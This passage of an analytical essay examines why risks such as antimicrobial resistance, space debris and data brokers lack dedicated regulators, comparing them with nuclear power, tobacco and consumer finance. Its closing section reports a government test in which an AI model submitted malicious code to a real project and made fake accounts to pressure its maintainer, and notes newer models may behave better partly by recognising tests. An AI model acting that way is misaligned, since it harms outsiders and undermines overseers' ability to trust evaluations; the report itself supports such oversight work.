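A bill to create an agency starts in a committee, whose chair can decline to hold a vote on it. If several committees share jurisdiction over the subject, each may want to oversee the new agency itself, as the House committees responsible for space and communications do. House leaders then choose which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, and one party seldom holds 60 seats. Both chambers must pass the same text, and overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in each.

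A bill with an 80% chance of passing each of six stages would have a 26% chance overall (0.8⁶) if the stages were independent. A bill that is popular in one chamber tends to be popular in the other, which raises the overall chance, but opponents can lower it by concentrating on whichever stage suits them.

In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that included a register of data brokers and a new privacy bureau within the FTC. California's leaders objected that it would override their state's law, and the chair of the corresponding Senate committee thought its enforcement provisions too weak. Neither chamber voted on it.

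In the 1970s, a campaign for a federal agency to represent consumers before other regulators was blocked at several stages of the legislative process. The Senate passed a bill in 1970 by 74 votes to 4, but a tie in the House Rules Committee stopped it. The House passed one in 1971 by 344 to 44, but a Senate filibuster blocked it the next year. In 1974, 64 senators voted to end another filibuster, two short of the two-thirds majority then required. Both chambers passed versions in 1975, but President Ford threatened a veto and the bill went no further. By 1978 the White House supported the idea, but business groups had organised against it and the House voted it down.

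Most agencies also depend on Congress for annual funding, so opponents who cannot repeal the law that created an agency may be able to cut its funding instead. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technologies, by ending its funding in 1995, but never repealed the law that created the office.

Congress does sometimes create new agencies. In July 2010, less than two years after a banking collapse, the Senate voted 60 to 39 to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Even then, the bill needed three Republican votes.

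### Policy drift

While a new bill waits, the old law stays in force as conditions change. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called this "policy drift" in a 2004 article in the *American Political Science Review*. He argued that American social programmes had come to cover a smaller share of the risks people faced, because jobs and families had become less secure and employers were offering less health insurance. Other scholars had looked for cuts and repeals and concluded that most of the programmes had survived the 1980s intact. The minimum wage is a simpler example. Congress set it at $7.25 an hour from July 2009 and left it there for the next sixteen years while prices rose by about half, so its value fell by a third without a vote to cut it.

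Drift suits opponents of regulation because they only have to block an update, which takes 41 senators and attracts little notice. But a law can also go out of date through inattention, so drift best explains a regulatory gap when someone proposed an update and others stopped it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act fits this pattern because its coverage still depends on how a buyer will use the data, and the 2022 bill would have covered brokers directly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that innovation can blur the legal categories that regulation depends on.

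Successful institutions can also keep the law from changing. *Emerging Commons and Tragic Institutions* (Daniels, 2007) extends the fable of the shared pasture. The herders agree on limits, save the grass and clear more land for grazing. Soil washes into the stream and harms the tribe's fishing, but only herders can vote on the pasture's rules, and they decide that fish are not their concern. Similarly, astronomers' objections to Reflect Orbital's orbiting mirror fell outside the purpose of the FCC's licences, which is to manage radio frequencies.

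### How opponents shape an agency's design

Even when a bill passes, its opponents have usually helped to write it. Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that nobody designs American agencies mainly to be effective. Supporters need some of their opponents' votes, and the opponents ask in return for features that weaken the agency, such as divided authority, slow procedures and many chances to appeal. Supporters also restrict the agency themselves, by specifying its duties in detail in case their rivals win the next election, and this constrains officials they like as well.

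Moe's examples included the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose founding law of 1972 required it to invite outsiders to draft safety standards before writing any itself. In 1981 Congress amended the law to make the commission rely on voluntary industry standards wherever they would adequately reduce a risk and most firms would comply.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also began with restrictions. A council of other financial regulators can overturn its rules by a two-thirds vote, and Congress exempted most car dealers from its authority. In 2011, 44 Republican senators vowed to block any nominee for director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the Bureau's budget. The Bureau had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013.

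David Lewis's *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) covers agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Lewis found that Congress was more likely to limit the president's control over a new agency, for example by giving its leaders fixed terms, when the president faced a strong opposing majority there. Agencies that presidents set up by their own orders had fewer such protections. In a separate article, Lewis found that 62% of the agencies created since 1946 had since ended, often after political power changed hands. He later found that protected agencies lasted longer.

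Lewis's data are good evidence that political conflict shapes an agency's structure, but they do not establish that the resulting agencies perform badly. Moe relied on case histories for that claim. Protection from presidential control can even help a strong agency survive a hostile president.

### The burden of proof

Even an agency with a sound law behind it must justify each rule. It has to publish a proposal, answer the important comments and, for major rules, compare costs with benefits. A court can then strike the rule down if the evidence or reasoning looks weak. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) argues that these demands are hardest to meet for new technologies, because nobody yet has the facts. Firms can add to the burden by flooding an agency with comments, knowing that a court will expect answers.

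The burden of justifying a rule can defeat it even when the danger is familiar. The Environmental Protection Agency issued a ban on asbestos, a mineral known to cause cancer, in 1989 after ten years of work. Two years later an appeals court struck down most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail to protect people adequately. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the agency banned the one type of asbestos still in use.

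A rule also needs something that inspectors can measure. New York banned driving while intoxicated in 1910, but police and juries had to judge drunkenness from a driver's behaviour. In the 1930s scientists learned to estimate a driver's blood alcohol from a breath sample, and in 1939 Indiana adopted a limit of 0.15%, decades after the danger had become obvious.

In Wansley's account, an industry grows stronger while its regulator gathers evidence. Start-ups with no lobbyists become large employers with a trade association. The big tobacco companies might briefly have favoured a ban on e-cigarettes, a rival product, but then they bought e-cigarette firms or started their own brands. The public also gets used to the technology. If mobile phones turned out to cause cancer, the public would resist restrictions today even if phone companies did not, whereas Congress could probably have restricted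 phones in 1990, when the United States had about 5 million subscribers.

Wansley admits that he cannot prove that this sequence holds generally and relies on his cases. Scholars also dispute how much procedure slows rule-making. Wansley cites a study of the Interior Department by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee that found only weak evidence of a serious problem, and a reply by Richard Pierce that criticised their method.

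The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its harms. Once the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a royal commission on the motor car that in 1908 thought the worst problem was dust from unsurfaced roads. He doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma and advised governments to prefer technologies that they could cheaply correct or abandon if harms emerged.

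### Temporary bans with experiments

Wansley proposes letting agencies act earlier, for a limited time. An agency would first have to show that a technology plausibly creates a significant risk, meaning that the feared harm is consistent with existing science. Fears about fluoride in drinking water would fail this test. The agency would then run experiments that randomly assign who uses the technology and with what safeguards. Meanwhile, it could ban the technology elsewhere to protect the results and to keep the industry from becoming too powerful to regulate. Afterwards, it would have to start an ordinary rulemaking or lift the ban. Courts would review whether the risk was plausible and whether the ban was too long or too broad, but not how the agency designed its experiments.

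Established firms might press an agency to ban a newcomer's product, though Wansley replies that they often prefer to buy the newcomer, as the tobacco companies did. A single experiment can mislead, and repeating it prolongs the ban. Some participants would bear a risk, or go without a benefit, for the sake of knowledge. A temporary ban may also become permanent. In 2008, to study large-scale fracking, the extraction of gas by cracking rock with pressurised liquid, New York State halted it, and in 2014 the state banned it. A defender could answer that the pause kept the option of a ban open.

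Wansley excludes risks that take decades to appear and doubts that experiments would be feasible or ethical for catastrophic ones. That leaves out much of antimicrobial resistance and any chain of collisions in orbit. Experiments are better suited to share trading. In 2005 the SEC lifted limits on short selling (betting that a price will fall) for about 1,000 shares, and after studying the results it abolished those limits for all shares in 2007. But when it planned a similar trial of exchange fees, exchanges sued, and in 2020 an appeals court ruled that the SEC lacked the authority to run it. Wansley's full scheme would need a new statute, which he thought Congress was very unlikely to pass.

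### Whether agencies regulate too much

The hurdles would be easier to defend if agencies tended to regulate too much. President Reagan believed they did, and in 1981 he made them send their rules to a White House office that compares costs with benefits. Later presidents kept this review, and in 2025 President Trump extended it to many independent agencies.

Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, found little support for the belief that agencies tend to over-regulate. By Olson's logic of collective action, a regulated industry should find it easier to influence an agency than the unorganised public does. Even if the Environmental Protection Agency favours regulation, the Department of Energy may oppose it.

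Bagley and Revesz also objected that the White House office checks only for too much regulation. Suppose that a rule costs $1 billion and brings $1.5 billion in benefits, while a stricter version would cost $1.5 billion and bring $3 billion. The office would pass the weaker rule because its benefits exceed its costs, although the stricter one has three times the net benefit. The office also generally does not review decisions not to regulate, though there have been exceptions, such as its 2001 letter urging the FDA to finish a rule on labelling trans fats in food. Bagley and Revesz argued that theories predicting too much regulation are no more plausible than theories predicting too little. This undercuts the case for a one-sided review, but it does not prove that agencies regulate too little.

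### How a gap reopens

An agency can become ineffective while the law that created it stays in force. In February 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's acting leaders told staff to stop nearly all work, and in April they sent dismissal notices to most of its roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the dismissals during a lawsuit. By then the Bureau had dropped cases it had filed and planned to halve its inspections, and in May it withdrew its data broker rule.

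In July 2025 Congress cut the ceiling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding by nearly half. It did so through a budget law, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority, so weakening the Bureau took fewer votes than creating it. The Bureau keeps the duties and powers Congress gave it in 2010, so no regulatory gap has formally reopened, but how well it protects consumers now depends on what its remaining staff have the time and permission to do.

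Protection from dismissal used to be the main legal defence against a sudden reversal of this kind. The Supreme Court removed it from the Bureau's single director in 2020, but commissions with several members kept it under a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. The president could dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

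In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal and overruled the precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss at will any officials who use that power by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies or suing on the government's behalf.

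### What Congress can still create

The decision leaves the FTC and its powers in place. Congress can still create a multi-member agency with fixed terms to write and enforce rules on a new risk, as long as the president can dismiss its leaders. Congress can probably also create an independent body that only investigates and reports, because Roberts treated such work as assisting Congress.

He set the Federal Reserve, the central bank, apart because it resembles the first national banks. On the same day, the justices ruled 5–4 that one of its governors, Lisa Cook, could keep her post while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). It would be hard to argue that a new technology regulator has the same history.

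The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests other safeguards, such as a minimum number of members for any decision or a supermajority requirement. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act, for example, a president who dismissed its two members from the other party would leave it unable to do anything. That would restrain a president who wanted to use the agency but suit one who wanted it idle.

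Some scholars conclude that an independent regulator is no longer possible. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, objects that any new federal regulator would answer to someone the president can fire, and prefers a standards board outside government, modelled on the one that sets international accounting rules. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, thinks Congress probably cannot make such a commission independent but wants one anyway. The president could publicly promise not to dismiss its members without cause, though no court would enforce the promise. Custom has sometimes been enough to protect regulators. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his separate opinion in the Slaughter case that no statute formally protects the SEC's members from dismissal, and that they had generally been independent in practice until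 the ruling.

Others think a regulator can do without legal independence. The Environmental Protection Agency has always had a single head whom the president can dismiss, and the FAA has been part of the Transportation Department since 1967. Even the dissenting justices, who wanted to keep the protection from removal, pointed out that presidents also influence agencies by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets, and that the FTC's priorities had shifted with each administration. But the FTC had two members left when the Court ruled, and the dissenters warned that reserving seats for the other party means little if the president can empty them.

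The history of the Environmental Protection Agency supports both views. Anne Gorsuch, who became its head in 1981, cut its budget and staff sharply. The House held her in contempt in 1982 for withholding documents. She resigned the next year, and Reagan brought back the agency's first head to restore its reputation. The agency recovered without legal independence, but it needed a scandal and a Congress willing to pursue it.

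The ruling's greatest effect may be on whether new agencies are created at all. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses the majority of "obliviousness to institutional consequence" and cites Gorsuch's opinion as the starkest account of the consequences, although he voted with the majority. He asked whether Congress would have given agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Taking that power back would probably require a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a president's veto. Supporters of a new agency could also once offer legislators who distrusted the president an agency whose leaders were protected from dismissal. Without that protection, those legislators have less reason to supply the last few votes a bill needs in the Senate.

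## Comparison with risks that did get a regulator

Congress has created agencies even though opponents can block them at many points, so these obstacles cannot fully explain why a risk has no regulator. The same doubt applies to the other seven conditions. For example, all four main cases show some split jurisdiction, but so did American aviation in 1957, a year before it got its agency. Studying only regulatory gaps creates the reverse of the problem that Dimitrov and Sprinz saw in studying only successful treaties.

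### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The sociologist Charles Ragin set out a way to compare small numbers of cases in *The Comparative Method* (1987). A statistician can estimate the effect of each cause separately with a thousand cases, but ten are too few. Ragin instead treated each case as a combination of conditions. The researcher lists the conditions present in each case beside its outcome, then removes those that make no difference. For instance, if two cases have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition is not needed to explain them. Ragin later allowed a condition to be partly present.

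If the lack of a focusing event were necessary for a risk to go without a dedicated regulator, no unregulated risk would have had such an event. Trading algorithms disprove this, because the Flash Crash was a focusing event and did not produce a dedicated regulator. The lack of a focusing event could still be sufficient, meaning that every risk without such an event stays without a dedicated regulator. Only a risk that got a dedicated regulator without a focusing event can disprove that.

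Ragin also stressed that different combinations can lead to the same result, so a condition may matter a great deal in one case and be absent from another. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways (2⁸), and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. The comparison below therefore follows Ragin's logic but does not apply his algebra.

This comparison covers only whether a dedicated regulator exists, which is a narrower question than whether the gap is closed. In two of the five new cases, nuclear power and offshore drilling, an existing body already had the duty and the power to control the risk, but its other duties conflicted with that one.

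### Two agencies that regulated what they promoted

The Atomic Energy Commission already ran America's nuclear weapons programme when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it two more tasks, to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how promoting the industry affected the way the commission regulated it. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie, and the commission granted a construction permit despite its safety advisers' reservations.

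The idea of separate agencies to promote and regulate nuclear power came up soon after 1954 but seemed premature while the industry barely existed. Confidence in the Atomic Energy Commission then declined. Its hearings on emergency cooling systems, which began in 1972 and took 135 days, exposed disagreements among its own experts. Also in 1972, its plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine failed after the state geologist and other scientists challenged the site.

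The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 also gave the nuclear industry's supporters a reason to want a separate regulator. President Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants, and presumably do it faster, while critics wanted a regulator that did not also have to promote the technology. Both sides agreed on separating the two duties, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974, and the new commission opened the following January. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the accident most associated with American nuclear regulation, came four years later, in March 1979. The nuclear case therefore contradicts both the idea that a dedicated regulator needs a disaster and the idea that a powerful incumbent prevents one from being created.

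Offshore drilling had a similar arrangement until a disaster ended it. From 1982, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service broken up in May, while the well was still leaking. From October 1, 2011, the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) oversaw safety, and separate offices handled leasing and revenue. BSEE says the split was meant to remove the old service's "complex and sometimes conflicting missions."

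Salazar did this under his department's own powers, which made the bureau quick to create but also easy to abolish. The House passed a bill that July to write a similar split into law, but the Senate never voted on it. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the bureau with the leasing bureau to form a Marine Minerals Administration. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, leaves the safety regulations in force and keeps revenue collection separate. In it, Burgum argues that the disaster came mainly from the failures of companies, not from the structure of the old service, and that two bureaus needed duplicate managers and computer systems.

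NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* points out that the independent commission that investigated the spill concluded that combining leasing and safety in one agency created dangerous conflicts of interest. NRDC is an environmental campaign group, but former investigators have given similar warnings, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026). The regulations survive and one body still has the duty and power to enforce them, so no regulatory gap has reopened. But that body now also leases the seabed, so offshore safety has lost its dedicated regulator after less than 15 years. The table below scores the case as it stood in 2011.

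### Two regulators that came without a disaster

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. The British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and its report of July 1984 recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on research with human embryos. These steps were a response to a moral objection rather than an accident, since many people thought it wrong to destroy an embryo.

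Parliament nearly banned embryo research instead. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by the MP Enoch Powell that would have allowed embryos to be used only to help an infertile woman become pregnant, but opponents used up the debating time and the bill lapsed. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) shows how the threat drove scientists to organise. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, and a campaign group, Progress, told MPs that research could prevent inherited disease. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when pollsters asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases. Five days before the decisive Commons vote in 1990, a London team announced the first pregnancies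 from embryos tested to avoid a genetic disease.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act passed in November 1990 and set up an authority to license clinics and research. According to *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of clinic staff, the promise of this authority was crucial to passing the Act because it made the science publicly accountable. Researchers supported the body that would regulate them because the likely alternative was a ban. Their voluntary code also led to a law, whereas in online advertising a voluntary code took the place of one.

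Of the risks that did get a regulator, tobacco most resembles antimicrobial resistance. Smoking kills people one at a time, decades after they start, so no single day of deaths stands out. The US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer. When the American Public Health Association later petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to cap the tar in cigarettes at 21 milligrams, Congress responded by exempting tobacco from the law on hazardous substances. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also exempts tobacco, according to a CDC list of tobacco laws. In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering the drug nicotine, but the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that Congress had never given it that power.

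By then the industry was weaker and less united. States had sued the companies over the cost of treating smokers, and the lawsuits made damaging internal documents public. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising. Philip Morris, the largest company, came to support FDA regulation. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because restrictions on advertising would help the leading brand stay ahead. The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17, and President Obama signed it on June 22, 2009, more than ten years after Congress first tried to give the FDA this authority (Krisberg 2009, *Tobacco law a long-awaited victory for public health*).

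The FDA then set up a Center for Tobacco Products. The center is part of an existing regulator, so one could call this closure by assignment. But it has its own director and its only job is controlling tobacco, so it also fits the definition of a dedicated regulator.

### Consumer finance and its seven agencies

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the power to protect American borrowers. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, protecting borrowers was not the main focus of any of them, and none had the tools to oversee the whole market. The Federal Reserve gained the power in 1994 to ban unfair practices by all mortgage lenders, but it did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. A bank could also change its main regulator by changing its type of charter, as the large mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007.

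That year Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, published an article proposing one agency to check the safety of loans, much as the Consumer Product Safety Commission checks toasters. Like Curtis's plan for the airspace, the design was ready before the crisis, in this case the banking crisis of 2008. Lenders still had more at stake individually, since they knew what a strict agency would cost them, while the gains would be spread across tens of millions of borrowers. The crisis did not remove the industry's advantage, and the car dealers got their exemption, but it produced a majority in Congress for the agency. The law moved most of the seven agencies' consumer powers to the new Bureau, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)*.

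### Ten cases side by side

The table describes each closed case just before the decision that created its regulator, and the four gaps as of December 2026. "Yes" means the condition held for the main part of the risk. "Partly" means it held for a substantial part or had clearly weakened. "No" means it was absent or minor.

| Case | No focusing event | Untraceable harm | Lopsided stakes | Split jurisdiction | Absorption | Voluntary substitute | Cross-border dependence | High hurdles |
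|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No dedicated regulator** | | | | | | | | |
| Antimicrobial resistance | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Space debris | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes |
| Data brokers | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | no | yes |
| Trading algorithms | no | no | partly | partly | yes | partly | no | yes |
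| **Dedicated regulator created** | | | | | | | | |
| Aviation, 1958 | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Nuclear power, 1974 | yes | partly | partly | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Embryo research, UK, 1990 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | partly |
| Tobacco, 2009 | yes | partly | partly | partly | no | partly | no | yes |
| Consumer finance, 2010 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
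| Offshore drilling, 2011 | no | no | yes | partly | no | partly | no | no |

Several marks are debatable. Nuclear power is marked "yes" for "no focusing event" because the oil embargo was a shock to energy supplies, not a harm caused by reactors. Someone who counted any crisis would mark it "partly". Tobacco is also marked "yes" because the uproar over a 1994 hearing, where seven company chiefs denied that nicotine was addictive, was about their conduct, and deaths continued at the usual rate. Data brokers are marked "partly" because two murders alarmed the public, and the second led to a law protecting judges, but neither forced a decision about the whole industry.

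"High hurdles" gets "yes" wherever a new regulator needed an Act of Congress, even one that passed easily, as in 1958. Trading algorithms therefore get "yes", although the SEC can write rules without Congress. Britain gets "partly" because its embryo authority also needed a law, but a government with a Commons majority faces fewer veto points. The Voluntary Licensing Authority counts as a full voluntary substitute because it served in place of a law for five years, even though its founders expected a law to follow.

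Offshore drilling gets a "yes" for lopsided stakes because the oil companies were few and well organised, and the government earned royalties from drilling. It gets a "partly" for split jurisdiction because the Coast Guard shared responsibility for the rigs.

### Which conditions separate the two groups

High hurdles are present in all four gaps, so they could be necessary for a gap. But they are also fully present in four of the six closed cases, so they barely help tell the groups apart. Lopsided stakes and split jurisdiction each appear, at least partly, in all four gaps and in four of the six closed cases. The lack of a focusing event doesn't separate the groups any better. If "yes" counts as 1 and "partly" as a half, it averages exactly 0.5 in both.

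These results show that a risk can get a regulator despite divided authorities and organised opponents. Those conditions are still relevant, since split jurisdiction may well have delayed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for decades.

Three conditions separate the groups better. Cross-border dependence is fully present in antimicrobial resistance and space debris, but in no closed case. Untraceable harm is fully present in antimicrobial resistance and data brokers, and at most partly present in the closed cases. Absorption is the only condition that appears to some degree in every gap and in no closed case. Every gap has at least one of the three in full and no closed case does, so the table is consistent with each condition being enough on its own to keep a risk from getting a dedicated regulator. No single condition has to be fully present, because each is partial or missing in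 at least one gap.

The result for absorption is weaker than it looks because the definition is partly circular. A risk counts as absorbed only if demand for a new agency has gone, which rules out any risk for which Congress created one. If the test were instead whether an existing body had covered most of the risk ten years earlier, nuclear power and offshore drilling would both change to "yes". The Atomic Energy Commission would have earned a firm "yes" in 1964, as would the Minerals Management Service in 2001. The condition would then no longer separate the risks that got a dedicated regulator from those that did not. A sounder conclusion is that absorption lasts as long as the existing agency keeps its reputation. The Atomic Energy Commission lost its reputation over a decade of disputes, while the Minerals Management Service lost what reputation it had in a few weeks.

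The most useful combination of conditions is fully lopsided stakes and the complete absence of a focusing event. No risk that got a regulator had both, though some had one. Consumer finance and offshore drilling had fully lopsided stakes, but each had a catastrophe that overwhelmed the industry's advantage. Nuclear power, embryo research and tobacco had no catastrophe, but in each an important part of the regulated side wanted the regulator. Utilities hoped for faster licences, scientists feared a ban, and Philip Morris expected to keep its market share. Among the risks without a dedicated regulator, data brokers come closest to having both conditions.

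Support from the regulated industry seems to deserve more weight than it gets in the list of eight conditions, where it appears only as the opposite of lopsided stakes. Industry support may also affect what kind of regulator emerges, since firms that ask for an agency usually have a view on what it should do.

Aviation and algorithmic trading both had sudden, well-documented failures. The SEC and CFTC could write new rules for trading algorithms within months, whereas no agency in 1957 could order a military jet out of an airliner's path. Existing agencies' power to fix the problem seems to have mattered more than the size of the shock.

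### How long the closed cases waited

In the six closed cases, the decision on a regulator came 12 to 45 years after the risk was recognized.

- **Embryo research:** 12 years, from the first IVF birth in 1978 to the Act of 1990.
- **Nuclear power:** 20 years, from the Act that opened the industry in 1954 to 1974.
- **Aviation:** 32 years, from the first federal rules in 1926 to 1958.
- **Offshore drilling:** 42 years, from the Santa Barbara blowout, a large spill off California in 1969, to 2011.
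- **Consumer finance:** 42 years, from the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made lenders disclose the cost of credit, to 2010.
- **Tobacco:** 45 years, from the Surgeon General's report of 1964 to 2009.

Among the risks that got a dedicated federal regulator, the median wait was 37 years. Trading algorithm failures, at 16 years, and data brokers, at 30, are below that median, so their lack of a regulator is not yet unusual. Space debris, at 48 years, and antimicrobial resistance, at 81, have already gone without a regulator for longer than any of the risks that got one. They are also the two risks with full cross-border dependence.

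The length of each wait depends heavily on the starting date. Consumer finance went without a dedicated regulator for three years, counting from Warren's article, and offshore drilling for 29, counting from 1982, when one service took over both leasing and inspection. Different starting dates would change the median but would hardly affect the position of antimicrobial resistance, which has gone without a regulator for almost twice as long as tobacco did.

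### What ten cases cannot settle

Cross-border dependence and untraceable harm each have two "yes" marks, both on the four gaps. Two marks placed at random among the ten cases would both land there about 13% of the time (4/10 × 3/9), so with eight conditions, one or two such patterns could easily arise by chance. Governments can also sometimes control a risk that no country could remove alone, as they did with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which are not in the table.

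The six closed cases are also unrepresentative, because each was chosen to test a particular idea and all are American or British. A random sample would include many regulators that legislatures created without a disaster or a fight, which would probably make focusing events look even less important.

Hindsight affects the marks as well. Anyone scoring the Atomic Energy Commission today knows that Congress abolished it, and is likely to notice its failures more than its successes. Walker and Wellock point out that the disputes obscured the strict requirements its staff had imposed against the industry's wishes. A better test would be to give historical files to several people who did not know the outcome and compare their marks, but this is difficult with such famous events. Scoring a current risk avoids the problem because nobody knows the outcome yet.

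### Evidence from larger samples

Research on many countries finds that regulators often spread by imitation. Gilardi, Jordana and Levi-Faur (2006), in *Regulation in the Age of Globalization*, counted independent agencies in seven sectors of 36 countries. The number rose from 23 in 1986 to 169 by the end of 2002, or from 9% to 67% of the possible total if each sector in each country could have one. Far fewer disasters occurred in that period than new agencies were created.

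Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, in *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies*, extended the count to 48 countries and 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007. They asked whether governments were copying other countries or other sectors at home, and found that the sources of imitation changed as the agencies spread. They criticised theories that explain the spread mainly by causes within each country.

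This is a serious challenge to a list of conditions that mostly describes one country's politics. A minister who wants a telecommunications regulator can copy dozens of existing ones. For antimicrobial resistance and space debris, no country has a well-known regulator with power over the whole risk that others could copy, though for data brokers the European authorities and California both offer something to copy. But the count of agencies covers sectors in which many countries already have regulators, so it leaves out risks that no country has given to an agency and cannot explain why they lack one.

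An agency can still be abolished or changed after it is created. Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that, for federal agencies founded after 1946, the risk of abolition rises in the early years and falls later. They attributed this pattern to politicians needing time to learn whether an agency works. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). In the 1990s it had what Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues call a "near-death experience" in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. It is now carrying out a 2025 order from President Trump to change how it works.

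The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is younger and in more danger. In June 2026, a federal appeals court blocked a plan to immediately cut about two-thirds of its staff (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). In July, a judge approved an agreement with the staff union that pauses mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

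In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin examined why one country controls some risks much more strictly than others. They compared nine British regulatory arrangements, including those for dangerous dogs, pesticides in food, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. They tested three explanations: that the state steps in where markets and courts fail, that it follows public opinion, and that it follows organised interests. None accounted for all nine, though organised interests came closest.

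Radon is the second largest cause of lung cancer in Britain after smoking, but its regulation depended on where people were exposed to it. Employers had legal duties to control it, while householders mostly received advice and decided for themselves whether to pay for repairs. Many householders did nothing. Inspectors could visit a workplace and hold an employer responsible, but forcing families to repair their homes would have imposed the cost on the people the government was trying to protect.

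## Who oversees AI alignment failures today

Applying the eight conditions to AI alignment failures requires knowing who already has authority over them. Governments watch advanced AI much more closely than they did a year ago, but many of their powers deal with what people might do with a model rather than harm the model might cause without anyone asking for it.

### Alignment failure, misuse and ordinary faults

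An alignment failure happens when an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim, for example by asking a model to write a computer virus. An ordinary fault involves no aim, as when Knight Capital's eighth server ran an old function in 2012 exactly as a programmer had written it. A misaligned system may pursue its task competently but use means that the people who set the task would have forbidden.

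The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute documented the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

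When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a simple mix-up between the exercise and the real world does not explain its behaviour. The conditions were unusual, since companies normally release models with safeguards on. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising a test.

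Outsiders often cannot tell whether a failure is misuse, an ordinary fault or an alignment failure. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its models may have targeted government websites. That would be misuse if a user had told them to, an ordinary fault if a badly configured test had listed the wrong addresses, and an alignment failure if the models had chosen the websites themselves as a means to some other end. Only someone with the models' logs can tell which it was, so an overseer who relies on the company's account cannot check that account.

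### Early access and export controls in Washington

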